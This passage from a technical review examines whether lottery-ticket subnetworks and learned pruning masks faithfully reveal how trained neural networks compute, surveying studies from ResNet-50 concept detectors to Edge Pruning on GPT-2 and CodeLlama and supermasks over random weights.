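Frankle and Carbin conjectured that gradient descent in a dense network finds and trains a well-initialised subset of the weights. If so, the ticket would show which weights did the learning. They said they had not tested this. They also found that the ticket's weights move further during training than other weights do, so their starting values are not already close to a solution.

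There is reason to expect the two networks to resemble each other somewhat. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) summarises work from 2022 in which the mask helps indicate where in weight space a good solution lies, and training is robust enough to return there after pruning and rewinding. But individual units can still have different roles in good solutions from the same region, so how far the roles carry over has to be measured in both networks.

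### Concept detectors in a pruned ResNet-50

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, made that comparison for ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. In each round, they pruned 20% of the weights, rewound the remaining weights to their values at an early training step, and retrained the network. They considered whether pruning would make the network easier to interpret by removing clutter, make it harder to interpret by forcing the network to compress its concepts, or make no difference.

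Their measure was network dissection, which compares where a unit is active with where a labelled concept appears. For each unit, the method marks the image positions where the unit's activation is in the top 0.5%. The score is the area where the marked region and the concept overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If a unit marks 100 pixels, a dog covers 200 and they overlap in 20, the score is 20/280, or 0.07. A unit counts as a concept detector if its score for some concept exceeds the low threshold of 0.05.

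Frankle and Bau applied this to the 2,048 units in the last group of layers, in three separately trained networks. The number of concept detectors stayed about level until 16.8% of the weights remained, so pruning to that point made the networks neither harder nor easier to interpret by this measure. With further pruning, the number declined gradually. Accuracy followed nearly the same course, matching the original at 16.8% and falling a percentage point below it at 10%. They concluded that the weights superfluous for accuracy are also superfluous for this kind of interpretability.

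The total number of concept detectors can stay stable even as individual units change. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the original detectors still detected some concept, and about 70% of those detected the same one, so about 56% of the dense network's detectors kept their concept. This is substantial overlap, but it would make the ticket an unreliable guide to any particular unit. There is no baseline comparison with a dense network retrained from the same early weights, and some of that network's units might also have changed concepts.

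Another experiment suggests that pruning can create such detectors without retraining. In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) ran IMP on a ResNet-18 for small photographs, pruning 40% of the weights in each of eight rounds and rewinding the rest to their random initial values. They counted interpretable neurons after each rewind, before the network trained again. The count rose with successive rounds even though the surviving weights had the same values each time. Most of the newly interpretable neurons they describe responded to simple things such as colours.

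Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the mask encodes something learned. They cite earlier evidence that IMP tends to remove weights that training was already moving towards zero, so removing them does part of what training would have done. A simpler explanation is that a neuron with few connections left responds to something simple, no matter which connections remain. Their case study doesn't include random masks of the same sparsity, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. Under either one, an interpretable neuron in a ticket may not have had an interpretable counterpart in the dense network.

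### Changing concepts and heatmaps

In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) studied what networks rely on when they classify birds and skin lesions. They pruned 10% of the weights at a time. At each stage they used the network's internal representation of an image to score human concepts such as "grey breast", and trained a linear classifier to predict the label from those scores. They took the concepts with the largest weights in this classifier as the explanation.

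The explanations changed with pruning. The unpruned network's top concepts for a house sparrow were a grey breast, black upperparts and a brown main colour. With 23% of the weights left, the top concepts were a grey breast, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill. For malignant lesions, the pruned network's top three concepts included a typical pigment network, which Ghosh and Batmanghelich call clinically irrelevant. A heatmap for one bird species also spread from the bird's body to the background, though they compared heatmaps only by eye.

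These sparse networks were not winning tickets, because their accuracy on birds had fallen from 84.8% to 48% with about 28% of the weights left. A network that gets half its answers wrong can be expected to rely on different evidence, so the result doesn't show that a ticket with full accuracy would change in the same way.

The concept classifier also raises a doubt about the method. At that same sparsity, it was right 66% of the time, 18 points above the network it was supposed to explain. Ghosh and Batmanghelich see this as evidence that pruned networks use the concepts. But a classifier that is so much more accurate than the network cannot closely describe how the network decides. It shows which concepts can be extracted from the network's representation, and the network itself may ignore some of them.

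### Unstable subnetworks in BERT

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, asked whether good subnetworks could help people understand BERT, a language model that is first trained on general text and then finetuned for a task. They finetuned BERT on nine language tasks and pruned it both by magnitude and, separately, by removing whole attention heads and MLP layers. They estimated the importance of each head and MLP layer from how strongly the loss responds to switching it off. They stopped pruning before performance fell below 90% of the full model's.

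They called the subnetwork that remained after pruning "good". For comparison, they built a random subnetwork of the same size and a "bad" one, made as far as possible from the parts that pruning had removed. They then reset all three to BERT's pretrained weights and finetuned them again.

With magnitude pruning, the good subnetworks mostly matched the full model, the random ones did worse and the bad ones did worst. When whole heads and layers were pruned instead, random subnetworks mostly performed as well as the good ones after retraining. Even the bad ones averaged 0.67 across the nine tasks, close to the 0.68 of an older kind of language model. If most subnetworks can be retrained successfully, successful retraining isn't evidence that a particular one was special.

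Prasanna and colleagues reasoned that if the good subnetworks performed well because of linguistic knowledge, roughly the same heads should survive each time the pruning was repeated. They repeated it with five random initialisations of the small output layer that finetuning adds to BERT. Agreement on which heads survived was low, with a Fleiss' kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) between 0.15 and 0.32 on every task. At any stage most heads had low importance scores, so removing any of them would have worked about equally well. The surviving heads did not necessarily have linguistically meaningful attention patterns.

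This instability concerns heads, and magnitude masks might be more consistent. Prasanna and colleagues deliberately used the same data to find the subnetworks and to score them, because they wanted to know what BERT had learned for that data. Even with that advantage, they found no stable set of parts to interpret.

### Tickets that reveal what a task needs

IMP gives much clearer results about which inputs matter. Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to agents that learn by trial and error. One agent had to collect coins on a grid while avoiding poison and two patrolling enemies. It received the grid as separate layers of pixels, one of which marked the enemies' positions.

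Pruning removed every connection from many of these pixels. In the enemy layer, it removed only pixels for places the enemies could never reach. Similar patterns appeared in simplified arcade games. In Space Invaders, the mask dropped information about enemy bullets more than one step away from the agent, which could dodge without it. A person can look at such a mask and see what the task requires. When Vischer and colleagues trained a dense network on only the pixels that survived in the grid task, it learned as quickly as one that received them all.

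Magnitude pruning eventually removes the weights attached to pixels that are always zero. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the signal it receives, so these weights stay at their initial values while others grow. Initialisation therefore affects whether they are pruned. Vischer and colleagues pruned all layers against a common threshold and found that, in some tasks, removing irrelevant inputs depended on a suitable scale for each layer's starting weights.

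The experiments shuffled the mask, the starting weights, or both within each layer to separate their contributions. In fully connected agents, shuffling the surviving starting weights did little harm as long as the mask stayed intact, but shuffling the mask as well sharply reduced how far the agents could be pruned. Most of the benefit for these agents therefore came from the choice of which connections to keep. The starting weights mattered more in convolutional agents.

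This is strong evidence about the task but weaker evidence about the dense agent. A pixel that is always zero cannot influence any agent, so for such pixels the mask is accurate about both. But a bullet two steps away does vary, and the dense agent may well have used it. As with Mozer and Smolensky's trains, the mask shows only that an agent can do without that information, not that the dense agent did.

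### Sparse subnetworks in grokking

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied this in *A Tale of Two Circuits* using sparse parity, a task in which the answer depends only on whether an odd number of a few particular input bits are 1. They found that a dense subnetwork dominated the predictions while the network generalised poorly, and a largely distinct sparse one took over at the transition to good generalisation. The weights of a small group of neurons grew rapidly, while those of the other neurons slowly shrank.

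This is a favourable case for using pruning to find circuits, because the sparse subnetwork is part of the network that learned the task and can perform it without retraining. It also helps that the task has a compact solution and that training itself shrinks the rest of the network.

*Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023) retrains tickets taken from a network after it has generalised. These tickets generalise much sooner than dense networks whose weights have the same overall size. Matching the size matters because small weights are a common explanation of why networks stop memorising. The result suggests that the arrangement of the surviving connections carries part of the general solution, but it doesn't show that each neuron has the same function after retraining.

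### A network whose features can be read

To see what carries over, one needs a network in which every neuron's function is visible before pruning, after rewinding and after retraining. Bebchuk and Shavit built such a network in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026). It learns Boolean formulas made of four-variable clauses. A formula is true if all four variables in at least one clause are true.

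The network first mixes the input variables with a matrix C₀, which stands in for the earlier layers of a deeper model. A hidden layer with weights W₁ reads the mixture, and an output layer combines the hidden neurons. The individual entries of W₁ show no visible structure. But the product

C₁ = W₁C₀

gives the effect of every original variable on every hidden neuron. For any neuron and any clause, C₁ has four numbers, one for each variable in the clause. Bebchuk and Shavit call each such pairing of a neuron and a clause a location.

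Training produces two main sign patterns, called codes, at these locations. Neurons that push the answer towards yes tend to have four positive numbers (4P), so their activity is highest when the whole clause is true. Neurons that push the answer towards no tend to have one positive and three negative numbers (3N1P), and they respond when one variable is true without the others. One neuron can carry codes for several clauses, which is a form of superposition.

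Bebchuk and Shavit follow one representative run through the whole lottery ticket procedure. The mask keeps the 25% of entries in W₁ that were largest after dense training.

| State of the network | Values of the first-layer weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, trained | All, at their trained values | 0.978 |
| Masked, trained | 25%, at their trained values | 0.725 |
| Masked, rewound | 25%, at their initial values | 0.856 |
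| Masked, retrained | 25%, after a second training run | 0.963 |

Applying the mask to the trained network lowers accuracy from 0.978 to 0.725. Each entry of C₁ is a sum over many weights, and removing three-quarters of the terms destroys many of the codes. This subnetwork therefore fails the output check as an account of how the dense network works. When the subnetwork is retrained with the same mask, its accuracy reaches 0.963, so a successful lottery ticket can still be a poor circuit.

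The rise to 0.856 at the next step is stranger, because the surviving weights are now back at their random initial values and have learned nothing. The mask is acting as a supermask, one that makes a network with untrained weights perform a task. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, and the mixing matrix spreads them over a clause's four variables with the sign patterns (+, +, +, +), (+, −, +, −), (+, +, −, −) and (+, −, −, +). Adding up the four contributions gives

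(1.3, 0.5, 0.3, −0.1)

One sign is wrong for a 4P code. If the mask deletes the weight of 0.4, the sum becomes

(0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.3)

All four are positive, and the neuron has the code without any training. The 0.4 is not small, but the mask depends on the weights at the end of dense training, which may have shrunk it. In Bebchuk and Shavit's run, masking the initial weights created many codes in this way. Retraining then added more and brought accuracy to 0.963.

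### What the ticket preserved

The retrained network ended with a substantially different arrangement of codes from the dense network's and almost the same accuracy. Just after rewinding, one neuron carried a 4P code for a clause. Keeping that code would have left the neuron with four such codes, but during retraining it moved to a less crowded neuron.

Bebchuk and Shavit define a ticket by its starting locations, meaning which neurons are already close to a useful code for which clauses after masking and rewinding. Retraining turns many of these near-codes into exact ones. Different masks can produce the same set of locations. The family of codes carries over from the dense network, that is, which patterns occur for which clauses, regardless of the neuron.

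The evidence for this is a count of the dense network's codes that reappear in the retrained one. The recovery rate is consistently higher when a code may reappear on any neuron than when it must reappear on the same one. Part of that difference follows from the definitions, since dropping the same-neuron requirement can never lower the rate. A network that solves the task also needs some neuron to respond to each clause, so high accuracy nearly requires recovering the 4P families.

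A separate experiment with a random control gives better evidence. Its masks kept half the weights in a first layer of 32 neurons, chosen using a score in the style of Optimal Brain Surgeon. The values are averages over five seeds and three kinds of mixing matrix. A near-code has at most one wrong sign.

| Measure | Random mask | Ticket, rewound to the start | Ticket, rewound to epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
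| Accuracy after training | 0.736 | 0.767 | 0.769 |
| Near-codes among all locations, before retraining | 37.0% | 37.1% | 39.4% |
| Near-codes among locations that later became codes | 54.6% | 69.3% | 78.9% |
| Dense network's codes recovered on the same neuron | 20.0% | 52.8% | 54.3% |

The dense network scored 0.771. A ticket rewound to the start has no more near-codes overall than a random mask produces, but more of them are at the locations that end up mattering. Rewinding to epoch 10 strengthens this effect but barely changes accuracy.

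In the last row, slightly more than half of the dense network's codes return to the same neuron, compared with 20% for the random mask. The rest move or disappear. In ResNet-50, 56% of concept detectors kept their concept, though the two measures are too different to compare closely. In both cases, a researcher who used the retrained network to locate features in the original would often look in the wrong place.

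The mask's advantage also depends on the starting weights. When Bebchuk and Shavit combined the mask with new random weights, it lost part of its advantage, as Frankle and Carbin's masks had. Vischer and colleagues' fully connected agents lost little when their starting weights were shuffled, perhaps because their masks mainly recorded which inputs to ignore, which is useful whatever the weights are. In the Boolean network, by contrast, much of the mask's value comes from how the surviving weights add up.

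These results come from one small family of networks, with up to 256 hidden neurons, whose features the experimenters knew in advance. Bebchuk and Shavit present it as a laboratory model. They don't claim that the same codes occur in other architectures, but they expect the broader pattern to hold, in which a mask creates a useful starting state and retraining completes it. Testing that in a larger network would require another way to identify its features, since no one could read them directly from a matrix product.

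## Masks learned over a trained model's frozen weights

Retraining a lottery ticket creates a second network. Learning a mask over frozen weights avoids this because only the mask changes. Unlike magnitude pruning, it can also target a single behaviour. For example, a mask trained only on addition problems can remove everything that addition doesn't need.

Finding a good mask is difficult because each entry must be either 0 or 1. One could try every mask on the XOR network, since its three hidden units allow only 8 and its nine edges allow 512. But a model with n weights has 2ⁿ possible masks, which is too many to try when n is large. Gradient descent can't search them directly because it changes numbers a little at a time, and a mask entry can't take values between 0 and 1.

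### How to train a yes-or-no choice

The usual objective adds a penalty to the loss on the task:

task loss of f(x; m ⊙ θ) + λ Σⱼ mⱼ

The weights θ stay frozen and only the mask m changes. The sum counts the weights that the mask keeps, and λ is the penalty for each one. Removing a weight lowers the total loss if it raises the task loss by less than λ.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, made this objective trainable by replacing each mask entry with a random number z. Gradient descent then adjusts the distribution of z instead of choosing z itself. Their aim was to compress networks, so they trained the weights at the same time, but the distribution works equally well over frozen weights. They named it the hard-concrete distribution. Each mask entry has one adjustable number, its location log α, and all entries have the same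 temperature β. A draw takes four steps:

1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
3. Stretch s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 by computing s̄ = 1.2s − 0.1.
4. Clip the result to the range from 0 to 1, so that z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

Without the stretching and clipping, z could come close to 0 but never reach it. Here are three possible draws with location 0 and temperature 2/3, the temperature Louizos and colleagues used in their experiments.

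| u | s | s̄ | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1 |

The entry is exactly 0 whenever s is at most 0.1/1.2, or 1/12. At location 0, s/(1 − s) equals (u/(1 − u))^(3/2), so this happens when u/(1 − u) is at most 11^(−2/3), about 0.20, which means u is at most 0.168. The entry is therefore exactly 0 in about 17% of draws, by symmetry exactly 1 in about 17%, and in between in the remaining 66%. If training raises the location to 3, the entry is 0 in 1% of draws and 1 in 80%.

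The in-between draws make training possible, because a small change in the location changes z slightly and the task loss with it. Clipped draws give no such signal. The penalty is smooth too, since it now adds up the probability that each entry is nonzero:

P(z ≠ 0) = σ(log α − β log(0.1/1.1))

This is 0.83 at location 0. When training ends, the search turns each entry into a plain 0 or 1.

In-between mask values, however, are hard to interpret. An entry of 0.32 shrinks a weight to about a third of its size, and the rescaled network may compute something that no subnetwork of the original computes. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which rounds the random value to 0 or 1 on every forward pass so that the network always runs with a binary mask. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, ignores the rounding.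 Louizos and colleagues point out that this biases the gradient, but Csordás and colleagues reply that the errors can't accumulate, because each gradient path passes through at most one rounding step.

Continuous sparsification, a 2020 method, computes each mask entry deterministically as σ(c·s), where s is trainable and c rises on a fixed schedule during training. An entry with s = 0.05 rises from 0.51 at c = 1 to 0.99995 at c = 200, while one with s = −0.05 falls from 0.49 to 0.00005. Entries gradually move toward 0 or 1, so rounding the mask at the end of training changes almost nothing. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) chose this method in *Break It Down* because earlier work had found that it gave sparser and more accurate subnetworks than the random methods.

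### Weights, nodes or edges

A mask over individual weights gives the most detail. Csordás and colleagues compare units to wires, because two tasks can use the same unit even when different weights do the computing. A mask over nodes would show that the tasks share a unit, while a mask over weights could show that they use different weights. Node masks have far fewer entries and are easier to train, but they keep or remove a whole attention head at once.

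Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the mask on edges between components such as heads and MLP layers. If yⱼ is the output of component j on the real prompt and ỹⱼ its output on an altered prompt with a different answer, then component i receives

zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ

from it. At z = 1 the edge carries the real signal, and at z = 0 it carries the altered one, which is a form of resampling. This takes extra memory. A language model normally adds all the components' outputs into one running total, but here each component needs its own mixture, so the program has to store the outputs separately. A mask over weights has no such option. A zero there simply deletes a product, so the choice of what to mask also restricts the choice of ablation.

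The subnetwork a search finds also depends on the target used in the loss. If the loss compares the subnetwork's output with the correct labels, the search favors any subnetwork that gives right answers, even where the full model is wrong. If it compares the subnetwork's output probabilities with the full model's, as Edge Pruning does with KL divergence, the subnetwork must also reproduce the model's mistakes. The two targets require the same answers when the model is always right, but they differ when it is often wrong or when the labels cover only part of what it was trained to do.

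### Does a network reuse what it has learned?

Csordás and colleagues asked whether networks use different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse weights when the same function comes up twice. They trained one group of networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with a signal that specified the operation. They trained another group to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. In both groups, they froze the trained weights, learned a mask for one task, and tested the masked network on both tasks. They then inverted the mask to remove only the weights it had kept.

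The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The feedforward networks pass signals straight from input to output, while the LSTMs process their input over several time steps. The mask was trained on Task A.

| Network and tasks | A, with A's weights only | B, with A's weights only | A, without A's weights | B, without A's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward: addition (A), multiplication (B) | 100 | 0 | 13 | 69 |
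| LSTM: addition (A), multiplication (B) | 100 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Feedforward: a + b (A), c + d (B) | 100 | 1 | 20 | 94 |
| LSTM: a + b (A), c + d (B) | 100 | 1 | 2 | 100 |

Addition and multiplication each have weights that the other doesn't need, but removing the addition weights also damages multiplication. The two sums are much more separate even though they are the same function, so the networks had evidently learned addition separately for each. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reusing one module is difficult because the network would have to route data from two sources into it, and the weights that do the routing also change the data.

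These studies pass the output check because both the full and the masked networks were almost always right. Csordás and colleagues also masked only the early or only the late layers of several networks. Accuracy usually fell little, so the masked half still produced signals that the intact half could use. This is a partial role check, and a large feedforward network for the two sums failed it when they masked its early layers. As a control, they copied one sum's input and output weights to the other, which forced the hidden layers to treat both alike. The masks then showed almost complete sharing, so the method can detect reuse. They did not run the opposite control, a search in a network that lacks the function, and offered only arguments in its place.

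Another result complicates the claim that the network has two separate adders. When Csordás and colleagues removed the hidden-layer weights for one sum but left the input and output layers whole, accuracy was about 90% on both sums. The network therefore largely didn't need the removed weights in this setting, although they were sufficient to compute that sum in the subnetwork. The researchers suspect that the hidden layers contain several subnetworks that can each compute the sum, but say the cause remains unclear.

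Csordás and colleagues also used masks to study SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The network had learned all the combinations. They then trained a mask on data in which "jump" appeared only alone, while other verbs appeared in combinations. The resulting subnetwork did much worse when "jump" was combined with other words, and the mask had removed nearly half the output-layer weights for the jump action. They conclude that the network had learned patterns for particular combinations instead of a general rule for "twice". But if the network had learned a general rule, with a few weights leading from "jump" into it, those weights would also have been unnecessary on the mask's training data, and the penalty would have removed them.

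Their image experiments did test the masks on new inputs. They trained masks on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and measured accuracy on validation images from all ten. Accuracy on the omitted class fell by 40 to 60% in a small CNN and by almost 100% in ResNet-110, while accuracy on the other classes fell little. Some weights therefore matter mainly for one class, at least in the sense that the network can still classify the others without them.

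### Subroutines inside one task

Addition and multiplication are separate tasks, but Lepori and colleagues looked for steps within a single task. A network saw four images and had to pick the one that broke a rule. In the other three, one shape was inside another and touching it. The network could check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or it could match each image to a learned template for the whole rule.

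If the network has a separate subroutine for "inside", a mask trained on that distinction alone should give a subnetwork that does well when the answer depends on "inside" and worse when it depends on "touching". Removing the same subnetwork from the full model should have the reverse effect. Lepori and colleagues ran both tests on two image networks, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50, and on BERT-Small, a small language model that had to find sentences with grammatical agreement errors. For each task, they trained three copies of each model, then three masks per subroutine for each copy.

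In all 16 combinations of model type and subroutine, the subnetwork did significantly better on its own subroutine, but ablation had a significant effect in only 8. The difference matters because the subnetwork test is easy to pass. In a control, the same search also found subnetworks for one subroutine and not the other in networks with random, untrained weights. Ablation did not produce the predicted pattern in these untrained networks. It left the ResNet-50s at chance on everything and often hurt the wrong subroutine in the BERT models. For three of the ResNet-50 results, however, Lepori and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the trained networks from the untrained ones.

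Lepori and colleagues also chose settings in a way that favours the hypothesis. For each trained model and subroutine, they tried 24 combinations of learning rate, starting mask and layers to mask. Among those that gave an accurate subnetwork, they kept the one with the largest ablation effect on validation data. They then used the same settings for the untrained networks. Separate test examples check whether the effect holds on new inputs, but they don't remove the bias from selecting settings for the effect being tested. The evidence supports separable subroutines in some of these models, such as the ResNet-50s that combined "inside" with counting shapes, and is weak in others.

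Even in the successful cases, the output and role checks are incomplete. The mask's target was a label for "inside" alone, which the full model never gives as its answer, so there is no model output to match. Ablation shows that the removed weights matter more to one decision than to another, but not what any unit computes in the intact network.

### Removing edges greedily or all together

ACDC uses a greedy search instead of training a mask. It never restores an edge it has removed, so the result can depend on the order of testing. The number of tests also grows with the number of edges. Training a mask adjusts all its entries together and can account for interactions between edges, but the sparsity penalty favors dropping backup components, as ACDC's search also does.

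Bhaskar and colleagues used GPT-2 Small to compare Edge Pruning with ACDC and with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once. One task was to complete text such as "Then, B and A had a long argument. Afterwards B said to" with the other name, A. All the circuits in the table leave out about 96.6% of the edges.

| Method | KL from the model, 200 examples | Time | KL from the model, 100,000 examples | Time |
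|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a KL divergence of 0.69, so ACDC's circuit did worse than chance. These sentences came from 30 templates, and with a single template the three methods gave much closer results. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that judging edges one at a time works well enough on simple tasks but fails on varied ones.

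They scored the circuits on held-out examples, which they say earlier work had not done. They also partly tested whether edges play the same role in the circuit as in the full model, by removing each of the circuit's edges once from the circuit and once from the model. Every edge that was important to the model was also important to the circuit, and the two effects were almost proportional. Removing some edges had no effect on the model but a slight effect on the circuit. This comparison measures only how much an edge matters, and an edge could matter equally in both places while carrying different information. Twelve runs from different random starts gave about equally faithful circuits that shared only some of their edges.

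### Recovering a known circuit

Nobody knows the right circuit in an ordinary model, so Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two models whose circuits were known. They built these with Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into the weights of a small transformer. One program computes the fraction of x's seen so far in a sequence, and the other reverses a list. With zero ablation, Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly.

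This result shows that learned masks can find a clear circuit, but the test is limited. ACDC had also recovered its two compiled programs perfectly when it replaced removed activations with zeros, so the test doesn't show which method is better. Edge Pruning also needed different settings for each program. For list reversal, the researchers at first found it easy to penalise edges too little or too much, which they solved by training for 6,000 steps instead of the 720 they used for the other program. They could check their settings against the compiled model's known circuit, but an ordinary model has no comparable reference for deciding which of many possible sparsity levels is correct.

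Bhaskar and colleagues do not report running their search on a scrambled or untrained model. That control would be useful because Subnetwork Probing, the learned-mask method that Cao and colleagues introduced in 2021, partly succeeded on Conmy and colleagues' scrambled model. An edge mask for GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 adjustable entries, so the search has considerable freedom to fit a behaviour.

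### A circuit in a model with 13 billion weights

The largest test of Edge Pruning was on CodeLlama-13B, a language model for programming. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "(True or False) and True", either after a plain instruction or after three worked examples. Bhaskar and colleagues searched for one circuit for each type of prompt, and each search took about 35 hours on 32 high-end processors. They also built a circuit from only the edges that both circuits shared.

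| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, examples | Same answer as model, instruction | Same answer as model, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% | 90.0% | 79.0% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| Shared edges only | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% | 79.8% | 72.5% |

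The two circuits share 653 edges, whereas two random sets of the same sizes would share less than one on average. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model handles both prompts with largely the same mechanism. Some overlap was likely anyway, since both prompts end with an expression to read and call for True or False. By the measures in the last two columns, the circuits also match the model less closely than they do in accuracy. With the instruction, the first circuit's accuracy is within three points of the model's, but its answer differs from the model's one time in ten.

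The circuit still has more than a thousand edges, which makes it hard to interpret. In a small region of it, Bhaskar and colleagues found one attention head that attends from "and" or "or" to the value before it, and a later head that attends from the next value back to the operator. Together, the two heads might evaluate the expression. They behave the same way when the earlier value is a long nested expression, so the researchers conjecture, but have not tested, that the model predicts that expression's value first and checks the prediction later.

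### Requiring the subnetwork to work alone

A circuit from Edge Pruning or ACDC with resampling never runs entirely alone, because the removed edges still carry signals from an altered prompt. DiscoGP, introduced in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024), learns masks over weights and edges together and requires the remaining subnetwork to perform the task without the rest of the model. It also trains the mask so that the model fails when the subnetwork is removed. Because the search optimizes for both results, passing the output check and a test of necessity afterwards is weaker evidence than it would be for a method that had not trained for them. Working alone is also a debatable standard for an explanation. In the XOR network, h₃ had to stay under zero ablation mainly because it supplied a constant, and a circuit that works alone may need many such parts.

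### A subnetwork that outperforms its model

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, used Subnetwork Probing to test whether a model contains an ability that its outputs don't show. They trained small models to translate English into Japanese or to turn sentences into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "broke a cup on the table". In the new sentences, such phrases described indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects. They trained masks on some of the new sentences and scored the resulting subnetworks on others.

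| Task and new position of the phrase | Full model | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Translation, subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical formulas, indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Logical formulas, subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

On sentences like those in training, the subnetworks still scored between 94% and almost 100%. Kumon and Yanaka take the results as a sign that part of the trained model implements an algorithm for the new sentences. They then erased information about sentence structure from the internal signals of the full models and the subnetworks. Accuracy on the indirect-object sentences fell sharply in both, so both depend on structure. But in translation, the subnetwork kept some of its accuracy without the information about which word depends on which, so they conclude that it also uses a shortcut that doesn't follow the grammar. This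 experiment is a partial role check, since it compares what the subnetwork and the full model rely on.

The subnetworks pass the fresh-input check but fail the output check. In translation with indirect objects, the subnetwork is right on at least 44% of sentences where the full model is wrong, so it cannot describe how the full model produces its answers. It might be a working mechanism that other parts of the model normally suppress. But the mask was trained on examples of a construction the model had never seen, and choosing which parts to keep is a way of learning from those examples. Kumon and Yanaka chose Cao and colleagues' method because it has a reputation for adding little of its own. A subnetwork that is right nearly twice as often as its model casts doubt on that assumption, and accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the mask.

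## Masks over random weights as a control

To find out how much a mask can contribute to results like Kumon and Yanaka's, one can run the same kind of search on a network with fixed random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any skill its subnetwork has must come from the choice of which weights to keep.

### High accuracy from untrained weights

Zhou, Lan and colleagues came across supermasks while studying why lottery tickets train so well, in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019). When they held the pruned weights at their random starting values instead of at zero, the tickets generally did worse. They suspected that the zeros helped because training was already moving most of those weights towards zero. To test this, they set a pruned weight to zero only if it had moved towards zero during training, and otherwise left it at its starting value. These tickets did as well as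 the originals or better, while tickets made with the reverse rule did much worse.

If masking is a form of training, it should improve a network that has had no other training. An untrained network classifies about 10% of handwritten digits (MNIST) correctly. Applying an ordinary magnitude mask to the random starting weights raised this to nearly 40%. A mask that favoured weights that were large after training and had kept their sign raised it to about 80%.

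Those masks still came from a training run, so Zhou and colleagues also learned masks directly by gradient descent, with a trainable probability of keeping each weight. In some runs they rescaled the kept weights in each layer to make up for the missing ones. The table gives the best test accuracy, in per cent, across all pruning levels. The MLP classified digits, and the CNNs classified CIFAR-10 photographs.

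| Network | Mask from a training run | Learned mask | Learned mask, rescaled | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 79.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| CNN, 2 convolutional layers | 22.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| CNN, 4 convolutional layers | 23.7 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| CNN, 6 convolutional layers | 24.0 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They suspected that random sampling made the earlier search unstable, since it would hardly ever see the same subnetwork twice. Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives each weight a score and runs the network with only the k% of weights in each layer that have the highest scores. It then updates every score, including those of the weights it left out:

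s_uv ← s_uv − α (∂L/∂I_v) Z_u w_uv

Here w_uv is the fixed weight from node u to node v, Z_u is the output of u, I_v is the total input to v, L is the loss and α is the learning rate. The score of w_uv rises if a larger input to v would lower the loss and the weight would add to that input. A weight that would help often enough therefore re-enters the subnetwork.

| Network | Weights | Number in use | Accuracy |
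|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Trained | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Trained | 25 million | 76.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Trained | 69 million | 78.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Random, normally distributed | 7.6 million | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Random, normally distributed | 20.6 million | 68.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Equal size, random signs | 7.6 million | 68.6% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Equal size, random signs | 20.6 million | 73.3% |

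The last subnetwork performs as well as a trained ResNet-34 and has slightly fewer weights, all of them untrained. Finding it took 100 passes through the training images, so the network still learned from data, but what it learned is stored in the mask.

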